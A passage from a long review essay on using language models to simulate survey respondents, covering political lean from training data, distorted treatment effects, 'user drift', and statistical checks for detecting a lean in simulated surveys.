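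The axis comes partly from training data. Lu and colleagues moved two base models toward the assistant end of the axis while the models completed sentences such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". The completions then more often described a therapist or consultant, or someone friendly or kind, and less often mentioned spiritual or religious purposes. The assistant apparently draws on helpful, secular professionals who were already in the training text.

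That might help explain why religious people are hard to simulate. In SimBench, models' scores fell by 9.9 points when the prompt described how religious a group was, compared with 5.0 points for politics and 1.2 for gender. But for this comparison, Hu and colleagues tested only tuned models and chose questions on which groups differ a lot. To test the connection, researchers could move a model along the axis while it answers a survey and see whether its errors for religious people change.

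### Whose views the training text contains

Some developers publish their training data, so researchers can measure its political content directly. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three open models and used language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. More than 90 percent of every dataset was neutral, mostly because it had nothing to do with politics.

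| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, end of pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, instruction tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

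Language models that lean left might misjudge what counts as neutral, so the classification needs checking. In tests against human labels, the classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, which suggests that the real imbalance is larger than measured. A simpler count, based on the known politics of news outlets, also showed a left-leaning imbalance in the three pre-training datasets that record where each document came from.

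Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in the text with the models' positions on eight issues, including environmental protection, migration and welfare. They used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, and collected 2,160 answers to each by varying the wording and repeating the question. Olmo 3's answers pointed in the same direction after pre-training, after instruction tuning and after preference tuning. The base model's positions were weaker, and on two issues they weren't statistically significant. This is good evidence that Olmo 3's lean began before tuning.

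Across the pairs of models and datasets, the average correlation between the text's positions and the model's was high, at 0.88, but each correlation rests on only eight issues. The pre-training datasets also correlated closely with one another (0.96 on average), so the text behind one model would probably have predicted another model's positions almost as well. The results therefore can't establish that a particular dataset caused a particular lean, and Ceron and colleagues don't claim that they do.

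Even if the training text makes a model's own opinions lean left, its simulated participants need not. Argyle and colleagues proposed silicon samples because a researcher can replace the mix of people in the training text with the real mix. Suppose that half the public is on the left, and that 80 percent of the left and 40 percent of the right support a green policy, so real support is 60 percent. If the personas state people's politics in the real proportions and the model reproduces both support rates, the total will be right however many left-wing documents were in the training text. If the personas give only age and sex, the model has to infer each person's politics. If it does so in proportion to Dolma 3's documents, it will treat 64 percent of people as left-wing and put support at 66 percent. With the ratio in the instruction-tuning data, the result would be 75 percent.

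Park and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the liberal lean was larger with paragraphs that participants had written about themselves than with profiles that stated their party and ideology. But the assistant account also predicts a larger lean when the persona is vague, so the results don't rule it out.

### Training text as a source of stereotypes

Training text contains theories about people as well as people's opinions. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, examined how models simulate who believes and shares false claims. They used surveys of 486 Americans about health, 377 Americans about climate change and 708 South Koreans about politics during the pandemic. Each persona contained a real respondent's demographic facts, attitudes and media habits, and details about the people they had discussions with. A range of models then rated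 how accurate each false claim was and how willing the person would be to share it.

| Survey | Correlation of belief and sharing, people | Correlation of belief and sharing, simulated | Variance in belief explained by the profile, people | Variance in belief explained by the profile, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.61 | 0.93 | 7% | 83% |
| Climate change | 0.42 | 0.96 | 10% | 76% |
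| Pandemic politics | 0.34 | 0.75 | 23% | 74% |

Real people sometimes share a claim they doubt, perhaps because it is funny or signals which side they are on, but the simulated people hardly ever did. Their answers also depended far too much on attitudes such as trust in science and almost not at all on whom they talked to, although details of real respondents' social circles helped predict both belief and sharing.

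Choi and colleagues looked for a source in the published training text of the Olmo models, using a tool that finds passages related to a query. They collected 187 passages that link misinformation to one of the characteristics in the profiles. Trust in science, use of social media and health literacy appeared often, and the passages usually agreed on the direction of each link. The same factors dominated the reasoning that models wrote before answering, while social networks rarely came up. A plausible interpretation is that models were trained on many articles about who falls for misinformation and apply the articles' conclusions to everyone.

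The evidence for that interpretation is weak. Most of the simulated answers came from models whose training text is secret, and the search covered text from both pre-training and tuning, so it can't separate their effects. Choi and colleagues describe the search as exploratory and make no causal claim. They also report distances and associations, not whether simulated people believe too much or too little. Their study supports the idea that training text exaggerates differences between people, which is a separate matter from a lean in the average.

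### Knowledge the person would lack

Simulated participants who know too much could lean toward one answer on questions where that answer is closer to the evidence. A simulated participant who knows climate science will worry more about climate change than an average person who doesn't, even if the model has no preference about policy. The clearest example of this excess knowledge is Peng and colleagues' digital twins, which showed far more knowledge of fees and algorithms than the people they were modeled on.

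Knowledge also helps, however. Among eight models in SimBench, the ability to predict human answers was closely correlated with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning (0.94), and much less with scores in competition mathematics (0.48). This makes sense because predicting how a group answered depends partly on knowing about people. The correlation doesn't show that a model can answer as someone who knows less. Longer reasoning brought no real improvement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly, from 40.8 to 39.5, when it could reason before answering, and Hu and colleagues suspect that careful deliberation is a poor match for people's quick judgments.

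In principle, a model can simulate a character who lacks some of the model's knowledge. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to simulate both Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Asked about the 2024 Olympics, the simulated Bob would truthfully answer that he knows nothing about them. Whether real models switch between characters this cleanly is an open question, and a survey persona rarely specifies what the person doesn't know.

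### An experiment that would decide

Ceron and colleagues came close to the right experiment by putting the same statements to Olmo 3 at each stage of its training. What their study lacks is people. A decisive version would give every stage the personas of real survey respondents, ask the questions those respondents answered, and calculate the signed bias each time. The final bias then splits exactly into parts:

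final bias = base model's bias + change during instruction tuning + change during preference tuning.

Human answers are needed only to measure the base model's bias. The change at each training stage is the simulated mean after the stage minus the simulated mean before it, so the human mean cancels out. For example, if the base model's bias were +0.05 points, and the changes were +0.20 from training on instruction examples and +0.03 from the other stage, most of the lean would have appeared during training on the instruction examples.

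The researcher would have to extract answers in the same way at every stage of training, or a change of method could look like a change of values. Base models also spread their answers evenly, which understates support for popular policies and overstates it for unpopular ones. Tuning could remove this error and so appear to create a lean. Most of the error would cancel if the researcher chose questions so that the average human answers fell equally far above and below the midpoint of the scale.

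The choice of questions and personas would then separate the causes. Adding the person's party to the persona should shrink a lean that comes from the mix of people in the training text. A lean from ratings should also appear on questions with no political side, such as whether the person is always polite. If the lean comes from the model knowing more than the person would, it should affect answers to "people cause most global warming" more than answers to "I would pay more for green electricity". To test whether the assistant character causes the lean, the researcher could repeat the survey while moving the tuned model away from the assistant along Lu and colleagues' axis, though moving it too far makes models write in a mystical style.

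Comparing stages shows when a lean appears, but finding which examples caused it requires changing the examples and training the model again. Bhatia and colleagues showed that this is practical for small models. They generated a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then labeled one side's answers as preferred. With one training method, labeling the supportive answers as preferred raised Llama 3 3B's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53. Repeating the experiment with survey personas would show how much of such a change carries over to simulated participants. Only the developers of the strongest commercial models could run it on those models, because nobody else has the base versions.

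## Whether the lean distorts simulated experiments

Many researchers who use simulated participants don't need them to hold the right opinions. They want to know whether a message or policy would change opinions, so they run an experiment. One group sees the message, a control group doesn't, and the difference between the two averages is the treatment effect. A bias that is equal in both groups disappears in the subtraction. If b₁ is the signed bias in the treated group and b₀ the signed bias in the control group, then

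simulated effect = (human treated mean + b₁) − (human control mean + b₀) = human effect + (b₁ − b₀).

Suppose real participants' support for a carbon tax averages 60 out of 100 without a message and 65 with it, while simulated participants' support averages 70 and 75. The simulation overstates support by 10 points in both conditions but correctly estimates the message's effect as 5 points.

The best evidence for this defense comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 preregistered American survey experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 people. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for experiments still unpublished when the model's training data ended,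 so memory can't explain it. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), reported a correlation of 0.85.

But a correlation doesn't measure the size of effects. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points and the simulation gives 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect and every effect is three times too large. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate set of replications. GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of published main effects, but it often made them larger, and it found significant effects where the original studies had found none. Similarly, digital twins followed an organ-donation default that people ignored. So b₁ and b₀ in the formula must often differ.

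### A treatment that changes who is answering

A simulated experiment seems to have an advantage over a human one, because the same persona can answer both with and without the treatment, which no human experiment allows. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates effects by subtracting each persona's untreated answer from its treated one.

A persona prompt that describes a 30-year-old man leaves nearly everything else about him open, and the model fills in the rest from whatever else the prompt contains, including the treatment. Gui and Toubia (2023) pointed out in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that changing the treatment can therefore change features of the simulated person that should stay fixed. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*, a Google DeepMind study. In their example, the man talks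 to one of two health coaches. The model may play him as a serious athlete if the coach is technical, and as someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms.

Lin and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, in which people choose much of what they read and whom they talk to. Environmentalists read more environmental appeals, so an appeal in the prompt is evidence that the reader is an environmentalist. Put simply, the model calculates

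simulated mean in a group = Σ (mean answer of each type of person in that group) × P(type | treatment).

A real experiment assigns people at random, so the share of each type is the same in both groups.

For example, suppose greens rate a carbon tax at 80 points and skeptics rate it at 40, half the public belongs to each camp, and a message raises everyone's support by 2 points. Real support rises from 60 to 62. If the message leads the model to treat 60 percent of the personas as greens, simulated support in the treated group will be 0.6 × 82 + 0.4 × 42 = 66, and the effect will appear to be 6 points instead of 2. If the model instead assumes that only skeptics are given such messages, and treats 40 percent of the personas as greens, simulated support will be 58 and the message will appear to lower support by 2 points.

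To look for drift, Lin and colleagues asked simulated participants about characteristics that a treatment shouldn't change, such as race, citizenship and party. In one test, personas defined only by age and sex read a statement favoring one of two answers to a political question. In others, they talked to a chatbot that praised or criticized a book or film. The simulated populations usually differed between the two conditions, although two of the smaller models showed very little drift in the film test. Some difference would appear by chance in samples this small, and the political test also measured other political opinions, which a persuasive statement might change in real people too.

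More convincingly, the measured treatment effect changed as the researchers added details to the personas, then stabilized. It shouldn't have changed much if the two groups had been comparable from the start. General demographic facts sometimes made the drift worse, while religion and answers to questions closely related to the topic usually reduced it. The experiments had no human participants, so they don't show how close the final estimates were to the truth.

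A pull toward the model's default answer also makes the bias differ between groups, but in the opposite direction. If a simulated answer is 60 percent the group's real view and 40 percent a fixed default, any treatment effect shrinks to 60 percent of its real size. A fixed default therefore can't explain why simulated effects are usually too large. The treatment must also be changing which person the model simulates, or how persuadable that person is.

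### A control group with no room to move

Even if the model responds to a message just as people do, a strong lean can hide the effect. Suppose 60 percent of people support a policy without a message and 70 percent support it with one. The message multiplies the odds of support by about 1.56. If 95 percent of simulated participants already support the policy, the same change in the odds brings them only to 96.7 percent, so an effect of 10 points shrinks to 1.7 points.

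This also makes it harder to rank messages. A second message that would raise real people's support to 80 percent raises simulated support to 98.1 percent. Its lead over the first message falls from 10 points to 1.4, which researchers could easily miss in a small simulation.

Variance compression can hide an effect or exaggerate it. Suppose all the personas are alike and the model always gives the most likely answer. If a message raises real support from 60 to 70 percent, simulated support is 100 percent with or without the message. But if it raises real support from 48 to 52 percent, simulated support rises from 0 to 100 percent.

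### Eleven climate interventions in 62 countries

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether a simulation that reproduces people's answers well also reproduces treatment effects. They used a real experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries either received one of 11 interventions or served as controls. The interventions included a statement of the scientific consensus, news that growing numbers of people are acting on climate change, and a letter to future generations. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, which they measured with a task in which participants could get up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji rescaled all three measures to run from 0 to 100.

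GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku then simulated every participant. Each persona included the person's country, age, education, possessions, politics and estimate of how many climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change. Personas in the treated groups also received the text of the intervention. For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two kinds of regression to the human data. The table shows average errors in points, with the range across the models or regressions.

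| Method | Error in individual answers | Error in treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, profile only | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models predicted answers nearly as well as the regressions did, but their errors in estimating the interventions' effects were twice as large. The comparison favors the regressions because they were fitted to data from people who had received each intervention, and no such data exist for a new message.

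A model can predict people's answers accurately but not the effect of an intervention, or the reverse. Suppose an intervention raises belief from 70 to 72. A model that ignores the intervention and answers 70 for everyone is close to the truth in both groups but finds no effect, whereas one that answers 50 and 52 is wrong by 20 points each time but gets the effect exactly right. Answers are predictable mostly from the person and the question, which don't help much in predicting how far a particular text will change someone's belief.

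Countries with accurate simulated answers therefore did not reliably have accurate simulated effects. The rank correlation between the error in answers and the error in effects was only 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, three countries (Chile, China and Portugal) were among both the ten with the most accurate answers and the ten with the most accurate effects. Some of this mismatch is probably noise in the human results. Each of the 62 countries had 12 groups, with about 80 people per group on average. If their answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would shift a country's measured effect by about 3 points on average, so even a perfect forecast would have looked wrong in many countries.

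Li and Ji repeated the analysis with two other climate experiments. One tested six ways of preparing people to resist climate disinformation, with 5,948 participants in 12 countries. The other tested two messages about the scientific consensus, with 14,837 participants in 27 countries. In both experiments, greater accuracy in simulating participants' answers did not consistently go with greater accuracy in simulating the treatments' effects.

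### Why behavior was harder than attitudes

The largest errors were in tree planting. Among real people, belief in climate change was barely related to how many trees they earned (a correlation of 0.11). Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants the correlation was 0.39, although the model answered the questions about belief and action in separate sessions. Real people often agree with a message and then do nothing, but the model seems to have simulated people who act on their worry about the climate, so a message that changes their minds should also get trees planted.

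To test whether the model was responding to the arguments at all, Li and Ji rewrote three interventions. When they reversed the argument about scientific consensus, the model's overestimate of its effect on belief fell by 4.49 points, as expected if the model was responding to the argument. The error for action fell by 1.27 points when they reversed the argument but rose by 3.46 when they only weakened it. The other interventions showed no sensible pattern for action either.

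Adding to the prompt that behavior often changes less, or more slowly, than opinion didn't reliably reduce the error for action. The error fell by about 2 points for the consensus message and hardly changed for the message about other people's behavior. For an exercise in imagining one's future self, the error grew by 8 points, because the model had already been underestimating that effect.

### How better answers came with worse effects

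Li and Ji also imitated a researcher who wants to improve a simulation before running the real experiment. Such a researcher can compare prompts only by how well they reproduce the answers of people who have received no intervention. Li and Ji used this comparison to select two prompts from a larger set, then checked what each did to the treatment effects.

One prompt added the real answers of six similar people from the same country and experimental group. It gave the most accurate answers with all three models, with errors of 22.8 to 25.0 points, but it made the simulated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For action, the error in the effect rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points with Gemini and from 8.4 to 44.2 with Claude. This happened even though the examples for treated personas came from treated people, and so contained information about the real effect.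 The models may have copied a few examples too closely, turning small differences between the groups into large ones.

The other prompt had the model work out the person's environmental values and sense of obligation before answering. Its effect on the accuracy of answers was mixed, but it reduced the error in treatment effects in eight of the nine combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall. Choosing the prompt with the most accurate answers would not have given the smallest error in treatment effects.

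The second prompt's success complicates Li and Ji's explanation of the errors in behavior. The prompt raised the correlation between belief and action to 0.75, much further from the human figure, yet the effects it simulated were the most accurate. Perhaps reasoning about the person first, without the intervention, kept the answers close to the profile, so the intervention changed them less. Any method that predicts little change will do well where real effects are small.

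These results cover only climate experiments, simulated with small, inexpensive models that are now old. They also don't show that a green lean caused the errors, because the main measure of error gives its size but not its direction. But they do give reason to doubt that a simulation with accurate answers will also estimate experimental effects accurately.

These results also conflict less than they seem to with Ashokkumar and colleagues' high correlation, because strong effects are easier to tell from weak ones across 70 experiments on different subjects than across 11 appeals about the climate. Consistent with this, GPT-4's correlations were lower in a second set of 15 megastudies, large experiments that typically compare many treatments aimed at the same outcome.

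### Chatbots that persuaded mostly simulated people

The interventions in the climate experiment were fixed texts. *From Synthetic to Human* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) also tested persuasion by conversation. It had three groups of 1,200 participants: real Americans, simulated participants with those people's characteristics, and synthetic ones with computer-generated profiles. Each participant either read a fixed statement about climate change and plastic or had a five-round conversation with a chatbot. Some chatbots asked about the participant and adapted their arguments. Each statement or chatbot used one of four strategies, such as moral appeals or practical advice.

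The table shows some of the average before-to-after changes from the preprint *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, as a percentage of the scale.

| Measure | Real people | Simulated from real people | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
| Intention to act | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Green consumer values | +1.7 | +13.9 | +24.6 |
| Use of single-use plastic | +0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

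The simulated participants became much greener, while real people barely changed. Basing the profiles on real people roughly halved the exaggeration on the first three measures but didn't reduce it for plastic. The simulated participants' intentions rose far more than real people's even though they were greener before the conversation, at 77 percent of the scale compared with 71.

The answers about plastic are the most revealing because a short conversation can't change how much plastic someone has been using. Real people's reports stayed the same, but the simulated participants reported using much less afterwards. Doudkin and colleagues suspect social desirability bias, which is plausible because the chatbot has just explained which answer is respectable. User drift could also explain the change, since the model may infer from a conversation about the harm plastic does that it is playing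 someone who avoids it.

These are changes over time rather than differences between groups, so the argument that bias cancels doesn't apply to them. A comparison of two chatbots could still be correct if every synthetic participant moved 10 points too far regardless of what they had read, but we can't tell from this study whether it would be. Doudkin and colleagues report strongly negative correlations between people and synthetic participants across the four strategies, but each correlation has only four data points, and people's responses to the strategies hardly differed.

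The study also used simulation to choose its messages. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers tested seven strategies in 15,000 simulated interactions and kept four of the most effective. None of the four had more than a slight effect on people. No real person saw the rejected strategies, so we don't know whether they would have worked better.

### Testing a green message on simulated participants

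A simulated effect should not go into a budget or an impact forecast. In the chatbot study, policy support rose seven times as much among synthetic participants as among people, so a campaign planned on the synthetic figure would cost about seven times as much per point of support as expected. The risk is greatest for forecasts of behavior, such as whether people will insulate a home or give up a car, because a model may predict a change in behavior merely from a change in attitude.

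Using a simulation to decide which messages to test on people is easier to defend. Hullman and colleagues discuss proposals to use simulations only for relative information, such as which intervention performs best, and warn that the ranking will be coarser than it looks. Researchers can learn how much coarser only by comparing simulated rankings with human results in the same field. For green messages, this means treating a small difference between messages as a tie and choosing an outcome on which the simulated control group isn't already near the top of the scale.

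A follow-up experiment with people should include a few messages that the simulation ranked low. Testing only the top-ranked messages can show whether they work, but not whether a low-ranked message would have worked better.

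## How to detect a lean in a simulated survey

To test a simulated survey for a lean, a researcher needs questions that real people have also answered. Before seeing any responses, the researcher also needs to decide which answer option for each question is the green, progressive or respectable one. Most of the remaining work is ruling out other explanations, because questionnaire layout or the choice of prompt can produce something that looks like a lean.

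### Coding the items before seeing the answers

Before seeing the results, the researcher records which end of each item's scale is green or progressive and, separately, which end makes the respondent look good. Someone who codes the items afterward can find a reason to call almost any error progressive. Two people should code the items independently and drop any they disagree about. They could disagree, for example, about the Korean question on whether to expand renewable energy or prepare for floods, which has no clear green end.

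The coding can reverse the sign of an error. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* used a Baltimore survey in which a high score on one item meant that the person rarely walked. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulated residents averaged 0.30 and real ones 0.67, a raw error of −0.37. Because walking is the greener and healthier choice, the coded error is +0.37 for both environment and health.

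The survey should include items that help distinguish between possible causes of a lean. For example, attending religious services is respectable in much of America but not especially progressive, so if simulated participants report attending more often than real ones, that suggests social desirability bias rather than a progressive lean. The pro-environment answer should also be popular on some items and unpopular on others. Otherwise, a model that exaggerates the majority's view will seem to have a lean.

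### Collecting human answers

The human answers should come from the population that the silicon sample represents and be collected at about the same time, with the same question wording. Published surveys are cheap to use, but their results may be in the model's training data. The Baltimore researchers avoided this problem by registering GPT-4.1's answers to 22 new questions on 8 July 2026, before the year's fieldwork began, and then comparing them with the answers of 1,161 residents.

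When the human sample is small, small errors in the simulation can't be distinguished from sampling noise. With 100 people, the margin of error for an item's mean is about 0.2 standard deviations, and with 400 it is about 0.1. A researcher can estimate this noise by splitting the human sample in half at random and treating one half as the simulation. In Baltimore, the two halves' rankings of the questions by average answer had a correlation of 0.98, but their rankings by the gap between conservatives and liberals had a correlation of only 0.35. The model's ranking of these gaps had a correlation of 0.08 with the human ranking, but noise in the human ranking would have kept even a perfect simulation from scoring very high.

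### Changing the layout

Randomizing the order of the answer options keeps a preference for the first option from favoring one side. For an ordered scale, the researcher can reverse the order for half of the simulated participants. Ahnert and colleagues tested whether models gave the same answer when the options were reversed or labeled with letters. When models had to choose one option in a fixed format, agreement between versions was 0.74 for models with 32 to 70 billion parameters and 0.18 for those with 1 to 3 billion, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

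Reversing the wording of items separates a lean from a tendency to agree. Once both versions are coded so that plus means green,

lean = (error on the original + error on the reversed item) / 2

agreement = (error on the original − error on the reversed item) / 2.

If the errors are +0.5 and −0.1, the lean is 0.2, and the tendency to agree adds 0.3 to one error and subtracts 0.3 from the other. This tendency can be large in some models. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models simulate Lithuanian employees. The models were on average 0.24 human standard deviations more inclined to agree than real employees, with differences ranging from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

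The number of items in each prompt also affects the answers, as with GPT-4's flattering answers to longer batches of personality items. In the Lithuanian study, splitting the questionnaire into 12 prompts instead of one changed the answers of all five models tested, with an effect size of up to 1.26 for Llama 4 Maverick. The fairest comparison uses the version closest to what people saw. Human respondents remember earlier questions, but the "slow" sampling that Lam and colleagues describe resets the model's memory between prompts.

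It also helps to include a change that should make no difference, such as a typo. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared nine models' answers to 2,578 pairs of questions. Some pairs differed in ways known to affect people's answers, such as reversed options, and others differed only in typos. Every model's answers changed significantly with at least one kind of typo, although typos don't change people's answers. These models are now old, but the control is still useful. If reversing the options changes the answers no more than a few typos do, the researcher has no evidence of an order effect.

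Repeating the whole survey shows how much of the error is random. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), chance variation between runs accounted for 66 percent of the variance in answers from EXAONE, a Korean model, but the average error in three full runs stayed between 13.7 and 13.8 percentage points. Random variation mostly cancels out across a large sample, so a lean that persists over several runs is not just random sampling error.

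### Comparing signed and absolute errors

The main test for direction compares two averages over the same items. The average absolute error measures how wrong the simulation is, and the average signed error measures how much of that error is in the same direction. In this invented example, two models answer ten items. Errors are in standard deviations of the human answers, and a positive error means the model's answer was more green or progressive than people's.

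| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about climate change | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Support for a carbon tax | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Willingness to fly less | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Acceptance of divorce | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Support for same-sex adoption | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Favorable view of immigration | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Support for welfare spending | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Support for stricter gun laws | +0.4 | +0.4 |
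| Support for shorter prison sentences | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Support for a higher minimum wage | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Average absolute error** | **0.40** | **0.40** |
| **Average signed error** | **+0.34** | **+0.02** |

The two models are wrong by the same amount on every item, but a progressive lean shared across items accounts for 85 percent of Model A's error and 5 percent of Model B's. A researcher who looked only at climate worry and divorce would have thought the models were equally progressive.

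To check whether Model A's lean could be chance, the researcher can keep the sizes of the ten errors and try every combination of plus and minus signs. Only 12 of the 1,024 combinations, about 1.2 percent, give an average at least as far from zero as Model A's 0.34. For Model B, whose average is 0.02, the share is about 95 percent.

Ten items are still too few to show that Model B has no lean. The 95 percent confidence interval for its average error runs from about −0.31 to +0.35, so its lean could be as large as Model A's. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side of the average would take about 80 items, assuming their errors vary as much as these do. The items should also cover many topics, because ten questions about immigration may all share the same error. Averaging the errors within each topic before running the test gives every topic equal weight, regardless of how many questions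 it has.

If simulated liberals and conservatives err in opposite directions, their errors can cancel in the average signed error. But the simulated gap between the groups will still be wrong by the difference between their errors, as Hullman and colleagues show. The researcher should therefore repeat the test within each group that the study will compare.

A method can also lean less without being more accurate on individual answers. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) compares two ways of turning a model's written answers into ratings. When the model rated its own text, the average signed error was −0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.46. A method based on similarity of meaning brought the average closer to zero, at +0.08, but doubled the standard deviation to 0.93.

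### Comparing with the default answer

The researcher next runs the same items without the personas, changing nothing else. Suppose Model A's answers are on average 0.80 standard deviations too progressive by default and 0.34 too progressive with personas. The personas then remove more than half of the lean. If the default answers show no lean, the personas introduced the lean found in the simulated survey, perhaps through stereotypes.

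Personas sometimes have little effect. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models' answers to 31 World Values Survey questions with and without eight facts about each American respondent. The facts brought no clear overall improvement, and results for most questions barely changed. Among newer models, the effect varies widely. In the Lithuanian study, a profile of 11 facts raised the models' average similarity to real employees by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain was 0.61 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve.

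With several dozen items, the researcher can estimate the default's influence by fitting this equation across them:

simulated mean = a + h × human mean + d × default answer.

Here d measures the pull toward the default, and it was 0.4 in the invented climate survey. If the personas work well, d is close to 0 and h is close to 1. Noise in the human means lowers h and can raise d, which is another reason to avoid small human samples.

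Changing a single fact in the persona shows how much that fact affects the simulated answers. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė turned managers into non-managers and the reverse, the answers moved by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46 between the two groups. Swapping gender moved them by only 0.06, and real men and women did not differ significantly. In a political survey, the researcher would swap the persona's party. A shift much larger than the real gap between parties would suggest that the model exaggerates partisan differences.

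### Whether the items measure the same thing

High agreement between items that are added together to measure one attitude can be a warning in a simulated survey, although researchers usually welcome it. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave their models four questionnaires, with 68 items about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change, and compared the answers with those of 263 employees. In 79 percent of comparisons, the simulated answers were more internally consistent than the human ones. Two-thirds of the pairs of subscales in the simulated data were also too closely related to count as measures of distinct attitudes, as they should be, compared with one-third in the human data.

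Suchecki and Florès found the same problem in their simulated Europeans. Real people's answers to 15 questions varied in nearly ten independent ways, while the simulated answers varied in about five. This weakens the test for direction, because items that largely repeat one another provide less evidence than the same number of separate ones.

A difference in average scores also means little if the items work differently in people and models. Psychologists call the required similarity measurement invariance, which *Position* (2025), a paper on giving human tests to AI, explains with a model of roughly this form:

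answer to an item = starting level + loading × attitude + noise.

The loading is how strongly the attitude affects the answer. Suppose many people fly little because they can't afford to, while a model bases its answer only on concern for the climate. The starting level and loading will then differ between real and simulated people, and an error on "I rarely fly" won't show whether the simulated people are too concerned about the climate.

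Simulated scores can lean even when the relationships between items match those in human data, so checking those relationships is not enough. In *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), simulated data reproduced the grouping of items in three of four studies, but the starting levels matched in only two of the four.

The structure can also look right by chance. On the engagement questionnaire in the Lithuanian study, the similarity between the human and simulated structures averaged 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. But randomly shuffling the item labels gave 0.76, and ten of the 37 models did no better than chance. On the work-performance questionnaire, the similarity averaged 0.83, compared with 0.37 after shuffling, which is much stronger evidence of a real match.

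Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined measures of distributions, correlations, consistency and group differences into a score from 0 to 1. The best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that copies the human answer totals and the correlations between questions, scored 0.82 even though they had fitted it to other employees. The real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89. The models' pooled answers also showed significant results for four of seven indirect effects that were not detectable among people.

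### Whether the simulated people resemble real ones

A silicon sample can have the right totals on every question but contain combinations of answers that no real person gives. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) test for this by comparing complete sets of answers to 100 questions. They measure the distance from each real person to the most similar simulated participant, and take the 95th percentile of these distances to capture the people the simulation represents worst. They then divide it by the 95th percentile of the distances between real people and their nearest human neighbors. A result of 1 means that the silicon sample covers the population as well as another human sample would.

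| Source of the answers | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the human totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The language models did worse than a method that ignores every connection between a person's answers. That method and the copula had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted both to the people the simulations were meant to match. But correcting the models' totals on each question did not make them as accurate as the copula. Neither did generating 10,000 simulated people per group instead of 100, for the models tested at that size.

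Measuring the distance the other way, from each simulated participant to the nearest real person, shows what kind of error the model made. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.72 on the World Values Survey because it simulated people close to the typical and left out unusual ones. GPT-5.4 nano scored 1.17 on the American election survey, where some of its participants were unlike anyone in the human sample.

This check matters even when the average shows no lean. If a simulated sample has too few conservatives who support strict climate policies, it will be a poor guide for a campaign aimed at them. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) likewise found that simulated participants were most reliable for people with common patterns of answers, and almost useless for finding the clusters that real respondents form.

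### Fidelity curves over many questions

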